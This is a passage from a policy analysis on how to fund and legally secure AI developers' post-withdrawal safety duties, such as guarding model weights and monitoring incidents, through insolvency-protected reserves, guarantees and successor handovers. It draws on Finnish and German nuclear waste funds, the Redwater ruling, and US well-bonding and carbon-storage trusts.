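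An AI fund could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a developer closed and six analysts had to start watching its old models the following Monday. If their salaries depended on the next budget, the work might not begin for a year, and some of the models might be obsolete by then. The fund's managers should be able to pay for any task in an approved plan without asking the legislature again. The plan also matters for collecting charges, because Silberman's reasoning suggests that a developer could challenge a charge if the regulator had no workable account of what the money would pay for.

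### What happens when an AI developer goes bankrupt

In an American bankruptcy, everything the company owns becomes part of the estate, the pool of assets available to pay its debts. The company may keep running under court supervision while it reorganises, or a trustee may sell its assets. For an AI developer, the estate would include cash, chips, customer contracts, training data and, most importantly, its models' weights.

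Courts have very little experience with bankruptcies of AI companies. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, found almost no cases that could guide them. The best-known failure, Builder.ai, mainly concerned allegations that the company had exaggerated or invented its AI. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (2026), by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, considers firms that adapt or rent somebody else's model. It deliberately leaves out firms that both develop and provide their own, which are the ones that would pay into a reserve.

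Bankruptcy does not enlarge a company's property rights, as Chafetz and colleagues explain, so the estate gets only what the company had. A developer that trained a model itself will usually have a good claim to the weights, but it may have trained them on data that it only licensed. *The New Distressed Asset*, an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, points out that courts have not decided whether anyone can still use the model if that licence ends in the bankruptcy.

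A bankrupt developer can normally keep contracts that are worth having and reject the rest. An agreement with an outside laboratory to test old models brings in no money, so it would be an obvious one to reject. Licences are harder to keep. Many licences for data or software are non-exclusive, and these often can't pass to a buyer unless the licensor agrees. In some federal courts, including those covering California and Delaware, a bankrupt company can't keep such a licence even for its own use without the licensor's consent, if it would need that consent to transfer it. A developer could therefore lose tools it needs to run its models safely.

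A court can approve a sale "free and clear", so the buyer gets the assets without most of the seller's debts. Buyers may want the company's records as well as its model weights. Spencer Fane describes a market for failed companies' internal messages, engineering records and customer-service logs, which other developers can use as training data. An investigator would also need some of these records after an incident. If the records contain personal data and the sale would break the company's privacy policy, the court may appoint a privacy ombudsman. The court must consider the ombudsman's report, but the ombudsman cannot veto the sale.

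None of the three analyses addresses whether a buyer must keep monitoring the models. In its discussion of copyright, Spencer Fane says that a free-and-clear sale may protect a buyer from claims about what the old company did, but not from claims about the buyer's own later use of the model. By the same reasoning, a buyer that offered the model to the public would have to obey the safety laws that apply to its own business. A buyer that wanted only the engineers' notes, or that withheld the weights to remove a competitor, might have no duty to monitor the copies that customers already had.

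Old models that earn nothing may be impossible to sell. A bankruptcy trustee could sell the newest model to a rival and stop paying for the servers that hold the others. Canada's Supreme Court has ruled on a similar attempt involving oil wells.

### The Redwater decision

Redwater Energy, a small oil and gas company in Alberta, became insolvent in 2015. Most of its 84 wells were spent, and provincial law required the company to plug its old wells and restore the land. Grant Thornton, the accounting firm that took charge of its affairs, wanted to sell 17 of the most productive wells and give up responsibility for the rest. The money would have gone to Redwater's bank, and others would have had to pay to clean up the spent wells.

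Two lower courts sided with Grant Thornton, but the Supreme Court reversed them five to two in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd.* (2019). The Court had to decide whether the duty to clean up was an ordinary claim in bankruptcy. Under Canadian law, a regulator's order is an ordinary claim if the company owes the duty to a creditor, the duty arose before the bankruptcy, and a court can put a sufficiently certain value on it. The majority held that Alberta's regulator was not a creditor, because it was enforcing a duty owed to the public and stood to gain nothing financially. The majority also found that it was too uncertain whether the regulator would do the work itself and send a bill. The estate therefore had to pay for the clean-up before paying the bank.

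The dissenting judges thought the regulator was in substance collecting a debt ahead of other creditors. Their objection has some force, since lenders who can't predict an environmental bill may charge every company in the industry higher interest. But higher rates would also have a benefit, because they would push lenders to ask about old wells before lending.

The ranking can make a large difference. Suppose the invented developer with duties of €320 million goes bankrupt and its assets sell for €500 million. It owes €300 million to a bank that holds those assets as collateral and €880 million to other creditors.

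| Treatment of the duties | Money for the duties | Paid to the bank | Paid to other creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary claim | €53 million | €300 million | €147 million |
| Paid first, as in Redwater | €320 million | €180 million | Nothing |
| Already funded outside the estate | €320 million | €300 million | €200 million |

The last row looks best for everyone because it includes €320 million that the developer paid in earlier, which its shareholders and creditors went without at the time. In return, they gained certainty, because the bank knew when it made the loan that repayment would not compete with the duties for the developer's money.

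A Redwater rule for AI would be worth having, but it could not replace a reserve. It would give the duties first claim on an insolvent developer's estate, which may have few assets left. If those assets sold for only €100 million, at most €100 million would be available for the duties. Alberta's regulator also controlled the licences that any buyer of the wells would need, so it could block a sale that left the old wells behind. No regulator has similar control over a sale of model weights.

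American law lies in between. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court treated a clean-up order as an ordinary debt once the state was, in effect, only asking for money. A year later, in *Midlantic*, it ruled that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon contaminated property in breach of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A regulator might use *Midlantic* to stop a trustee from abandoning a server that holds dangerous model weights. It would be much harder to use the ruling to fund five years of reading incident reports, because a vague future risk is not an identified hazard.

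### Keeping the reserve out of the estate

A bankruptcy estate gets only what the company had, and this rule is also the best protection for a reserve. If the developer has already transferred the money to an independent fund and kept only a right to any surplus, its creditors can claim only that right. Either a private trust or a state fund can hold the money this way. One advantage of a state fund is that a regulator already has to set the target and approve the plan. Another is that the fund can continue when nobody is left to appoint a new trustee. It should keep a separate account for each developer, as Finland's does, so that a careful company does not pay for a reckless one.

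The law should also protect scheduled payments from being reversed in a later bankruptcy. Otherwise the most recent contributions would be the least secure, and they could be a large part of the total when models sell for only a year. Developers should not be able to pledge their holdings in the fund as collateral, except for their right to a final surplus.

If a developer became insolvent, a liquidator working for its creditors would have a strong incentive to seek a refund by arguing that the old models were harmless and the fund target far too high. The fund could therefore freeze refunds from the day of insolvency until somebody had finished the work it was meant to pay for. This would be hard on creditors if the original estimate was much too large, so an independent expert could review the estimate once a year and release money that was clearly unnecessary.

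A company can abandon its duties without going bankrupt, as Second Sight did. A regulator should therefore be able to use a developer's account whenever the developer stops doing the work and, after a warning, misses a short deadline to resume it.

### When the developer, weights and users are in different countries

Finnish nuclear waste has to stay in Finland, with narrow exceptions, so one legal system covers the company, the waste and the fund. An AI developer, by contrast, might have its headquarters in California, keep its weights on rented servers in Ireland and have most of its users in Germany and Brazil.

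If an AI developer went bankrupt in the United States, the American court would claim authority over its property worldwide. Courts in many other countries would cooperate, but an Irish data centre that had not been paid might switch off the servers before anyone sought a court's help. If European officials took over the monitoring and billed the American bankruptcy estate, they could not be sure of being paid even as ordinary creditors, because US bankruptcy law leaves open whether its courts should accept a foreign government's claims under public law. A reserve already held in Europe would avoid that dispute.

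Several governments might follow the same logic. If the United States, the EU and Britain each required the full €320 million, the developer would have to set aside €960 million for work that needs doing only once. Governments could divide the tasks instead. The country where the developer keeps its main copy of the weights could hold the money for guarding and deleting them, and each large market could hold a smaller sum for handling its own users' incident reports. The developer would have to tell regulators where its copies were and get permission to move the main one.

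A well-protected fund in Brussels could hire guards, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a data centre in Virginia. The money would have to come with a legal right to the weights that the developer granted while it was solvent and that a court in Virginia would enforce.

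## Investing the reserve and securing what it does not yet hold

Money that an AI developer pays into a separate fund may stay there for years before anyone needs it. Inflation will reduce what it can buy if the managers leave it idle, and bad investments may lose value just when the developer fails. The state also needs a way to collect whatever the developer has not yet paid in. Finland has detailed rules on all of this, but some would be dangerous if applied to AI developers.

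### How Finland invests the money

Under the act that Finland's parliament passed in 2026, nuclear companies may borrow back up to 60 percent of their fund targets. At least 20 percent of the fund must be available to the state, and at least another 20 percent must go into other investments. If the companies borrow the full 60 percent, these two minimums account for the rest.

A company with a target of €500 million can borrow slightly less than €300 million, because the fund first deducts the company's share of the fund's running costs. Each loan lasts three years, and if the company's target changes during that time, the lowest target sets the limit. The company's shareholders may borrow whatever the company does not. A borrower that has missed a payment on an earlier loan has no right to a new loan for the amount it owes.

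The borrower pays a market interest rate plus a margin, which is meant to preserve the value of the fund's capital. It must also pledge collateral. The fund has to check at least once a year that the collateral is still worth enough, and can demand more if it is not.

For the other investments, the managers must consider safety, returns, diversification and how easily they could sell. They may not buy shares or bonds in companies that use nuclear energy, although they may use investment funds in which such companies make up a minor part. This ban is odd because the lending rule requires the managers to lend such a company hundreds of millions of euros if it asks and has the collateral.

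At the end of 2025, the borrowers held about half of the fund's €3.0 billion. Fortum's parent company had borrowed the full 60 percent of its subsidiary's share in 2023, and TVO had borrowed about 50 percent of its own. Finnish government bonds made up 24.8 percent of the fund, and outside investment firms managed 25.5 percent. The fund made a profit of €99.5 million in 2025, a return of roughly 3.3 percent. It had made almost twice as much in 2024, but in 2025 the dollar fell against the euro, which reduced the value of the fund's foreign investments.

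### Why companies may borrow their money back

Finland first planned to deposit all the money in its nuclear waste fund with the Bank of Finland and collect interest, according to the working group report *Valtion ydinjätehuoltorahaston sijoitustoiminnan kehittäminen* (Liukko, Mäkipää and Kumpula, 2019). Politicians then decided to let the companies that paid in borrow back 75 percent. The official argument was that a company had to top up its holding if inflation eroded it, so it should have the chance to protect the money by earning as much as possible with it.

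Liukko and colleagues think the loans were probably also meant to give the power companies access to capital to invest in their business. In the early 1980s the Finnish authorities tightly regulated lending, and companies depended on banks for credit.

That motive had largely disappeared by 2019, because large Finnish companies could borrow on international markets. They had borrowed as much as they were entitled to from the fund until the end of 2016, but borrowed less once central banks had pushed market interest rates close to zero. The state could borrow from the fund on the same terms at the time, but it had stopped after 2013 because it could borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

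The loans also held down the fund's returns. The companies and the state decided every year how much to borrow, so the managers had to be able to sell everything else quickly. In practice they bought only Finnish government bonds, which returned an average of 2.8 percent a year from 2009 to 2018. Sweden's fund, which held a slightly wider range of bonds and took more interest-rate risk in later years, averaged about 3.8 percent, based on yearly figures from Liukko and colleagues. The loans earned even less when interest rates were low. In 2019 the Finnish fund earned €7.7 million on loans of almost €1.5 billion, or about 0.5 percent.

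The working group also worried that much of the collateral consisted of the borrowers' other businesses, and this concern matters more for AI. A company that could not pay for its waste work would probably also be deep in debt, and the business it had pledged might be worth less. The loan terms require a borrower to provide other collateral in that case, but a company in trouble may have none.

The fund's accounts for 2019, Valtion ydinjätehuoltorahasto (2020), list the collateral for its two loans. For €884.8 million lent to Fortum's parent company, the fund held shares in Kemijoki, a hydropower company. For €591.4 million lent to TVO, it held promissory notes from TVO's shareholders, each covering part of the loan in proportion to its stake. Hydropower shares would be good protection if a reactor broke down, because the dams would still generate electricity, but worse protection against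 a long fall in electricity prices, which would reduce revenue from both.

The working group, which included the nuclear companies, unanimously proposed cutting the limit, for example to 60 percent, to free some of the money for long-term investments with better returns. It proposed keeping the loans because the fund may exist until the 2120s and they might be useful in a financial crisis. That is a good reason for the companies but a weaker one for the public, because a financial crisis is also when companies are most likely to default.

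A 2020 draft of the reform, Hallitus' *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi ydinenergialain sekä Finanssivalvonnasta annetun lain 4 §:n*, includes Danske Bank's simulation of how different investment mixes would have performed from 2001 to 2019. The bank assumed that the other investments would match those of Finland's State Pension Fund.

| Loans to companies | Finnish government bonds | Other investments | Average yearly return | Worst year |
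|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | None | 2.9% | +0.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 3.5% | −0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 3.8% | −0.5% |
| None | 20% | 80% | 5.4% | −10.8% |

In the simulation, moving from the old limit to the new one would have added 0.6 percentage points to the annual return, or about €18 million a year on €3 billion, with hardly any extra risk. But the simulation understates the risk of lending because the loans never had a losing year in the data, so it could not show what would happen if a borrower and its collateral failed together.

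### When the investments lose value

A wider range of investments can fall in value, so the reform made the companies responsible for covering losses. Each company must provide a buffer of 3 percent of its fund target. The fund fills the buffer from the company's surplus if there is one, and otherwise the company provides cash or securities. If markets become unusually unstable, the fund can require companies to provide securities for another 2 percent within a month.

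If a company's holding falls more than 5 percent below its target at any time, the company also has a month to make up the difference with securities. At the end of each quarter the limit is 3 percent, and a company that exceeds it must restore the buffer as well.

Suppose a company has a target of €160 million and a buffer of €4.8 million, and its holding drops to €150 million. This 6.25 percent fall sets off the first alarm. The buffer covers €4.8 million of the €10 million shortfall, and the company must provide securities for the other €5.2 million. If the holding is still at €150 million when the quarter ends, the company must cover the full €10 million, which restores the buffer.

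The Finnish government expected such calls at most a few times in a decade. It estimated that the 3 percent buffer would initially cost the companies €0.2 million to €0.8 million in total, far less than the extra returns they could expect.

These calls protect the fund only while the company can meet them. Finland therefore applies different rules when the state has to take over a company's waste. The fund must call in the company's loans within a month, up to the amount the company owes the state. All the money reserved for that waste must then go into Finnish government bonds or the treasury, so the fund stops taking investment risks once there may be no company left to cover a loss.

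Calling in a loan does not guarantee that the borrower will repay it, and selling shares in a hydropower company could take months. Finland can probably wait. Liukko and colleagues estimate that even if the reactors at TVO's Olkiluoto plant suddenly stopped for good, the waste work would continue until the early 2050s, so the fund would never have to sell everything at once. But an AI fund might have to pay guards and analysts within days of a developer's failure.

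### Securities for the unpaid part

A Finnish company that has not yet reached its full target must also give the state securities. The formula is:

securities = 110% of the assessed liability − fund target

Suppose an AI developer has an assessed liability of €320 million and is halfway through its payments, with a fund target of €160 million. It would need securities worth €192 million, which is 110 percent of the liability (€352 million) minus the fund target. Once the target reached €320 million, it would still need €32 million in securities. The extra 10 percent is a margin in case the work costs more than expected. It would cover a modest underestimate, but not one as large as Britain's, where the estimated cost of closing the nuclear stations almost doubled.

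The economy ministry has to approve each security, and each must be valid for at least five years. The act that Eduskunta passed lists five acceptable forms:

- credit insurance from an insurance company
- a guarantee from a Finnish bank
- a guarantee from another Finnish organisation, if it is as reliable as the bank's or insurer's
- a pledge of the company's own money in a Finnish bank account
- a mortgage on property, for up to 75 percent of its likely sale price.

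The property cannot be the nuclear plant itself, which might be worth nothing if the company failed. The guarantors are liable as if the debt were their own, so the ministry does not have to pursue the company through the courts first.

The ministry can cash in the securities if the company defaults. The company must also replace any missing securities with cash. But a bank that has lost confidence in a company may refuse to renew an expiring guarantee, and the company in the example would then have to find up to €192 million in cash within about a month. If it could not, the ministry might have no valid guarantee left to call on. A law for AI developers should let the regulator collect on a guarantee shortly before it expires, unless the developer has already replaced it.

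### American bonds that were too small

American oil and gas companies have long had to provide a bond before they drill on federal land, so that the government can plug the wells if the companies do not. GAO examined these bonds in 2019 and found that they were worth an average of $2,122 per well in 2018. Plugging a well and restoring the land typically cost about $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one. Of the bonds that GAO could match to particular wells, 84 percent were probably too small even if every well was a low-cost one.

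The main reason was that the government usually required only the legal minimum, which it had not raised for decades. The minimum for a single lease was $10,000, set in 1960. A company could also cover all its wells on federal land nationwide with one $150,000 bond, an amount set in 1951. For a company with 100 wells, that came to $1,500 per well. The government raised the minimums in 2024, but it could not collect higher bonds from owners who had already disappeared.

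A flat bond for each AI developer would have the same defect. If a developer provided €5 million when it released its first model and nothing more for the next twenty models, the cover per model would shrink with every release, and inflation would reduce it further. American nuclear rules at least account for inflation. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reactor owners must annually adjust the amount they certify for decommissioning to reflect changes in the cost of labour, energy and waste burial.

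A large guarantee can also fail if the company giving it cannot pay. Several American states let financially strong coal companies guarantee the restoration of their own mines, which is known as self-bonding. When Arch Coal filed for bankruptcy in January 2016, Wyoming held about $486 million of its self-bonds. The state settled for a priority claim of up to $75 million, about 15 percent of the total, while the company reorganised. Arch survived and replaced its self-bonds with bonds from outside insurers, so Wyoming did not have to pay for the shortfall.

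Wyoming was lucky that Arch's mines were still worth running. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund fared worse when self-insured coal companies went bankrupt. In both cases the guarantee lost its value just when the authorities needed it. An AI developer's guarantee should therefore come from someone who could still pay if the developer collapsed.

### What an AI reserve should hold

Lending the money back to an AI developer would repeat the mistake. Suppose the developer has paid in the full €320 million, borrows back 60 percent (€192 million) with its chips as collateral, and fails three years later. By then newer chips have appeared, other struggling developers are selling theirs, and the fund gets only €48 million for the collateral. With the €128 million it did not lend, the fund has €176 million for work that will cost €320 million.

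Other collateral from the developer would be little better. Its shares would be almost worthless, and the weights of its models might be unsaleable or too dangerous to sell. Government bonds would be safe collateral, but a developer with €192 million of them could sell them and would hardly need the loan. In a shared fund like Finland's, the other developers would also have to absorb the €144 million loss, perhaps while their own sales were falling.

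If developers need the money for research, they can raise it from investors, who, unlike the public, choose to take the risk that a developer will fail.

Shares in AI companies would create a similar problem without any lending. When AI is booming, a few AI developers and their suppliers can make up a large part of the value of a broad share index, even if it contains hundreds of companies. If they account for 35 percent of the index and lose 60 percent of their value in a crash, while the other companies lose 15 percent, the index falls by almost 31 percent.

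The damage to a €320 million reserve depends on how much of it is in the index:

| Share of the reserve in the index | Loss in the crash | Left in the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | €79 million | €241 million |
| 20% | €20 million | €300 million |
| None | None | €320 million |

Even with 20 percent in the index, the reserve would fall by about 6 percent. Under Finland's rules, that loss would trigger the first alarm, and the fund would ask the developer for more security while the crash was ruining the developer.

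An AI fund could adapt Finland's ban on nuclear shares. The ban would have to cover developers, chipmakers, and the owners of data centres built mainly for AI. Finland's exception for investment funds with a minor nuclear holding would be too loose if AI companies made up a third of the index. No ban could remove all the risk, because a crash in AI would also hurt building firms that had expected to work on data centres and banks that had lent money for them. The managers could estimate this wider exposure by testing how the reserve would have fared in earlier technology crashes.

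The longer the duties last, the more the fund gives up by investing cautiously. In the invented example, earning 4 percent after inflation instead of 2 percent saves only €2 million if the duties last three years, which isn't worth much risk. If they last thirty years, it saves €56 million, so never buying shares would be expensive.

For short-term obligations, the managers could buy government bonds that mature when the payments fall due. If guarding the model weights will cost €10 million in each of the next three years, they can buy one set of bonds for each year and ignore changes in their market price before they mature. The bonds should be in the same currency as the payments, so that a falling dollar does not leave a European fund short of euros.

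For longer duties, the fund could put part of its money in shares outside the AI industry while the developer is healthy enough to cover a loss. It should move that money into government bonds when the developer withdraws its last model or shows signs of financial trouble. The Finnish rule delays this move until the state takes over the waste, which is reasonable for a reactor owner that may decline slowly. But an AI developer could go from a high valuation to insolvency within months, and a fund that waited until then might have to sell its shares at the bottom of the market.

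### Cash, bank guarantees and parent companies

Finland needs large securities mainly because operators of new nuclear plants can take up to 40 years to build up their reserves. Developers whose AI models sell for only a year or so would need to build theirs much faster. A regulator could ask for the full amount in cash before release, or accept a bank guarantee or a promise from the developer's parent company.

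| Arrangement | If the developer fails | Cost to an established developer | Cost to a new entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment before release | The fund already has the money | High, but affordable | Very high |
| Bank guarantee | The bank pays | A modest yearly fee | A fee, and often a full cash deposit |
| Parent company's guarantee | The parent pays, if it can | Almost nothing | Unavailable without a wealthy owner |

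Full payment up front is the safest option for the public but the hardest for a new company to afford, because the money is due before the model has earned anything. Suppose a start-up's duties will cost €20 million, its investors expect a return of 15 percent a year, and the fund earns 2 percent. Keeping €20 million in the fund then costs the investors about €2.6 million a year in lost returns, in addition to the cost of the work itself.

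A bank guarantee would be much cheaper if the bank trusted the start-up. With Finland's 10 percent margin, the start-up would need a guarantee of €22 million, and at a fee of 2 percent it would pay €440,000 a year. But a start-up with no profits or property would probably have to deposit the full €22 million with the bank. It would then have slightly more money locked up than if it had paid the fund directly, and would owe the fee as well. Credit insurance could be an alternative. Insurers are wary of covering harm caused by AI, but here they would be insuring a fixed sum known in advance.

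A parent company's guarantee costs the least, but the main objection is that it favours large technology companies, which could guarantee an AI subsidiary with a signature while an independent rival had to find cash. The guarantee might also be worth less than it seems, because a parent that had invested most of its money in chips and data centres would be in trouble at the same time as its subsidiary. A parent with profitable businesses outside AI could probably still pay. The regulator could adopt Finland's test and accept a parent's guarantee only if it was as reliable as a bank's. It should check this every year and demand a replacement if the parent's finances worsened.

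A regulator could reduce the burden on all developers by combining cash with a temporary bank guarantee. The developer with duties of €320 million could provide a guarantee for the full €352 million on the day of release. After six months of sales, it would pay €160 million into the fund, and the guarantee would fall to €192 million. Six months later, it would pay another €160 million, and the guarantee would fall to €32 million. At a fee of 2 percent a year, the guarantee would cost about €5.4 million in the first year. The developer could make its payments from revenue, and the public would be covered from the first day.

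The combination would help a start-up only if a bank was willing to guarantee the start-up's obligation. Small developers could guarantee one another, but a slump in AI might bankrupt several at once. A government that wanted more competition could provide the guarantee itself, charge the usual 2 percent, and limit the guarantee to the first year. In the example, the government would risk €22 million to earn at most €440,000, so taxpayers would lose money if more than about one in fifty of these start-ups failed without leaving any assets. That would be a subsidy to new AI companies, and the government should enter the expected loss in its budget when it signs the guarantee.

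## Handing the work to a successor when the developer is gone

If an AI developer fails or closes, another organisation has to take over its duties, such as guarding servers and reading incident reports. The successor needs staff, access to the models and legal powers as well as money. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that for nuclear waste the successor is often the state, because disposal is likely to outlast any single operator. The agency adds that whoever takes over the duty must also receive the money for it.

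### How Finland takes over a company's waste

Under section 374 of the act that Finland's parliament passed in 2026, the procedure begins when a company disobeys an official order to meet its waste duties, whether or not the company is bankrupt. If the company's conduct as a whole suggests that it cannot do all or part of the work, the government may order it to hand the waste over to the state. The state then does the remaining work, but the company still has to pay for it.

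The economy ministry estimates what the transferred waste will cost, and the fund sets apart part of the company's holding, which the state may spend only on that waste. The part set apart is proportional to the company's liability, so if the transferred waste makes up 60 percent of the total liability, the fund sets apart 60 percent of the holding. If this doesn't cover the estimate, the company has three months to make up the difference, after which the ministry can cash in the company's securities. The company must then raise the amount set apart to 125 percent of the estimate, which the ministry updates every year.

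The extra 25 percent is a claim on the company, so it is worth little if the company has no money. A company with a €400 million liability that had met all its obligations would have €400 million in the fund and securities worth €40 million. If it handed over all its waste, it would owe the fund another €100 million. If it were bankrupt, it could supply only the €40 million and a small buffer against investment losses, so the state would start with little more than 110 percent of the estimated cost. An AI regulator should therefore collect any safety margin while the developer is still in business.

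The act also covers waste with no identifiable owner. This waste passes to the state, and STUK, the radiation safety authority, can deal with it without a licence but must still follow the safety rules. An AI law could use a similar rule for dangerous weights found on a rented server after the customer has disappeared.

### Posiva and the closed repository

Finnish waste also passes to the state even when nothing has gone wrong. Fortum and TVO are responsible for the finances of Posiva, their joint disposal firm, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). On 22 October 2026 the government licensed Posiva to operate its repository, Onkalo, until the end of 2070. No other country has licensed the operation of a spent fuel repository.

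Posiva will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year. The work should continue until the 2120s, so Posiva will need another licence after 2070. Posiva cannot start until STUK has inspected the facility, and it has not announced a start date.

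Once Posiva has filled and closed the tunnels, the state will become responsible for the fuel, even if Fortum and TVO are still in business. Posiva must identify and store the essential data about the disposal work so that the state can use it later.

Under section 229 of the act, the fund target must eventually include the state's reasonable costs for supervision and other measures after the repository closes. When STUK accepts that the repository has closed permanently, section 246 requires the fund to move this money from the company's holding to a share reserved for the state, which can use it only for work after closure.

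The closest Finnish parallel to monitoring a withdrawn AI model is monitoring a nuclear waste repository after the producer has left. The most expensive work is over, and a public body monitors the site with money the producer paid in earlier. But a repository stays in one place and its designers intended it to remain safe without supervision, while copies of a withdrawn model may remain on customers' servers and somebody could steal the weights.

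The Finnish rules on yearly top-ups and refunds apply to waste that a company hands over after failing to do the work, but not to the state's share after closure. If supervision costs more than expected, the state will have to pay the difference. That risk may be small for a sealed tunnel, but nobody has much experience of what monitoring AI costs, so the regulator would need either a larger margin or a fixed end date for the monitoring.

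### Germany's one-off payment

Germany moved the duty to dispose of nuclear waste to the state before anyone had chosen a site for a repository. On 3 July 2017 the operators of its 25 nuclear power plants paid €24.1 billion to a new public foundation, KENFO. In return, the federal government took over the cost of storing and disposing of their waste. The operators kept the duty to dismantle the plants.

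The companies paid the amounts they had already recorded in their accounts for this work, plus a risk surcharge of €6.2 billion (*Very Long-Term Funding*, 2024), which added roughly a third. The European Commission found the deal compatible with its state aid rules (Kraev, 2017, *EC Clears Creation Of €24 Billion Public Fund For Handling Radwaste*). Such a review matters because a government that takes on a duty for less than its real cost is subsidising the companies.

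KENFO invests the money and refunds the government's waste costs every year. It had paid out €3.6 billion by the end of 2023. It aims to finance disposal until the end of the century without taking in any more money, but *Very Long-Term Funding* says the fund may well run short. The arrangement has no regular review of costs and no way to ask the companies for more. The paper also finds it unclear whether the money covers 500 years of monitoring. German law aimed for a choice of site by 2031, but the federal disposal company announced a delay in 2022.

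The German government now has cash instead of a claim on power companies that might not exist in 2080. This is an advantage, but taxpayers carry nearly all the risk of rising costs. Britain's estimate for closing its nuclear stations almost doubled in sixteen years, and a surcharge of one-third on the original estimate would have covered only about a third of the increase.

A lump sum would be reasonable for AI duties with a fixed length and a predictable cost, such as keeping a technical file for ten years. It would work poorly for open-ended monitoring, because the developer would have an incentive to hand over the model just before its problems became known. Germany's division of labour is more useful. A developer could keep the jobs it can finish quickly, such as moving customers to another model and deleting spare copies, and leave the long-term work to a successor.

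### Carbon stores that pass to the state

Companies that store carbon dioxide underground also have duties that outlast their income, because somebody has to check for leaks long after the companies stop earning money from injecting the gas. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), a company can transfer a closed site to the authorities once all the available evidence indicates that the gas will stay there permanently. At least 20 years must normally pass first. The company must also seal the site, remove its injection equipment and make a payment under Article 20 that covers at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring.

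The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Carbon Dioxide Underground Storage* lets a company transfer a storage site to the state ten years after injection ends, if the company shows that the gas is stable and the equipment sound. The state then takes ownership of the site and the gas, returns the company's bonds and releases it from all regulatory requirements. A fee on each ton injected goes into a trust fund for later monitoring. The law makes this money available in advance, so officials can spend it without a new vote each year. The need for such votes has helped keep the American nuclear waste fund idle.

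North Dakota's fee for its carbon dioxide storage trust fund was seven cents a ton in 2022. Five planned or operating projects were expected to store a combined total of at most 7.38 million tons a year, which would bring in $516,600 a year, according to North Dakota Mineral Resources' *Carbon Dioxide Storage Facility Trust Fund* (2022). The law requires a report every four years on whether the money will be enough. The 2022 report gives the expected income but doesn't estimate the cost of monitoring, so readers can't tell whether the fund will cover it. The next report is due in December 2026.

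The North Dakota Administrative Code's *Storage facility fees* adds a second safeguard by requiring the company to pay more into the trust fund if the fund is too small when a site is ready to close. The company therefore pays a per-unit levy and may then owe a charge based on the liability just before the transfer. This combination is sensible, but it depends on the company still having money, possibly a decade or more after its income from the site has stopped.

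Colorado created a public body in 2025 to manage its closed carbon storage sites. Hundley (2025), in *Geologic Storage Stewardship Fees*, recommends an initial fee of 8 to 12 cents a ton, with a review after three years. One reason is that Colorado's projects are fairly small but will have the same basic costs as larger ones. The state can add a fee for sites whose operators have disappeared, but only if it finds that such cases are likely and that existing money won't cover them. Hundley advises against this for now. Unlike North Dakota, Colorado leaves civil, contractual and criminal liability with the company after a site is transferred.

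These funds are useful as designs, but there is little evidence of how well they work. North Dakota's first project began injecting in June 2022, so the state cannot take over any site before 2032. Carbon dioxide also becomes less likely to leak as it settles into the rock, whereas a stored AI model stays just as capable, and people may find new ways around its safeguards. The model does matter less once anyone can download a better one.

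An AI developer could hand over a model on similar terms but after a much shorter wait. The regulator might require two years without a serious incident after the model's withdrawal, a full list of remaining copies and a final payment to match the latest cost estimate. A wait of ten or twenty years would make the transfer useless for a developer that is unlikely to last that long.

### What should trigger a forced handover

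Finland's test would suit AI developers in one respect, because it also covers a solvent company that has stopped doing the work. On its own, though, it would be too slow. Spent fuel can stay in a guarded pool while ministers deliberate, but somebody could copy a developer's weights within days of its security staff leaving.

STUK, Finland's nuclear safety regulator, can halt or restrict a nuclear operation at once, for up to 14 days, if the operation may put people in immediate danger. An AI regulator could have a similar power to send in the successor's staff for 14 days to guard the weights, preserve the logs and keep essential safety work going. A court would decide within that time whether to make the handover permanent.

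Developers would have to report certain warning signs within a day, such as an unpaid data-centre bill, the loss of most of the security team or preparations for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy filing should not trigger a permanent handover by itself, because many companies keep operating while they reorganise. If another firm buys the developer and accepts its duties, that firm can become the successor and take over the developer's account in the fund.

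A power to seize weights is also dangerous. Officials could use a minor breach as a pretext to take a company's most valuable asset, and news of a seizure could scare off lenders who might have saved the company. The emergency power should therefore allow the successor to guard and preserve a model, but not to copy it, offer it to customers or study it for other purposes. If the developer resumes its duties, it should regain full control.

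### What the successor would need

| What changes hands | Why the successor needs it | How the developer can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To test the model, store it or delete it | Keep a register of every copy, including backups |
| Keys | To read encrypted weights | Divide each key among several holders |
| Software | To run the model with its original safety filters | Store a complete working version |
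| Records | To recognise known faults and contact affected customers | Update the file after every release and incident |
| Staff knowledge | To fill gaps in the written instructions | Sign standby contracts with key employees |
| Accounts and addresses | To receive reports and warn users | Authorise the transfer in advance |
| Legal authority | To enter a data centre and give orders there | Grant the rights while solvent |

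The register of copies is easy to overlook, but a successor that deletes the main copy of a model achieves little if backups remain with a cloud company it doesn't know about. The register should also list customers who have the model on their own servers and any modified versions the developer made for them.

Staff knowledge is harder to transfer than files. The engineers who know why a safety filter fails on certain requests may have new jobs within a month of a bankruptcy. The fund could pay for their help under contracts they signed before the bankruptcy. Six engineers on annual salaries of €200,000 would cost €600,000 for six months, a small part of the €320 million in the earlier example. The law would have to override any secrecy agreement or clause in a new employment contract that stopped them from talking to the successor.

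A rehearsal would reveal many of the gaps in the handover. Before handling real fuel, Posiva sealed non-radioactive copies of fuel elements in four full-size canisters. An AI developer's successor could practise the same way with a harmless model of the same size as the developer's. Once a year, its staff would try to start the model from the stored files, using only the documents and contacts they would have after a bankruptcy. They would then compare the model's answers with the developer's recorded test results.

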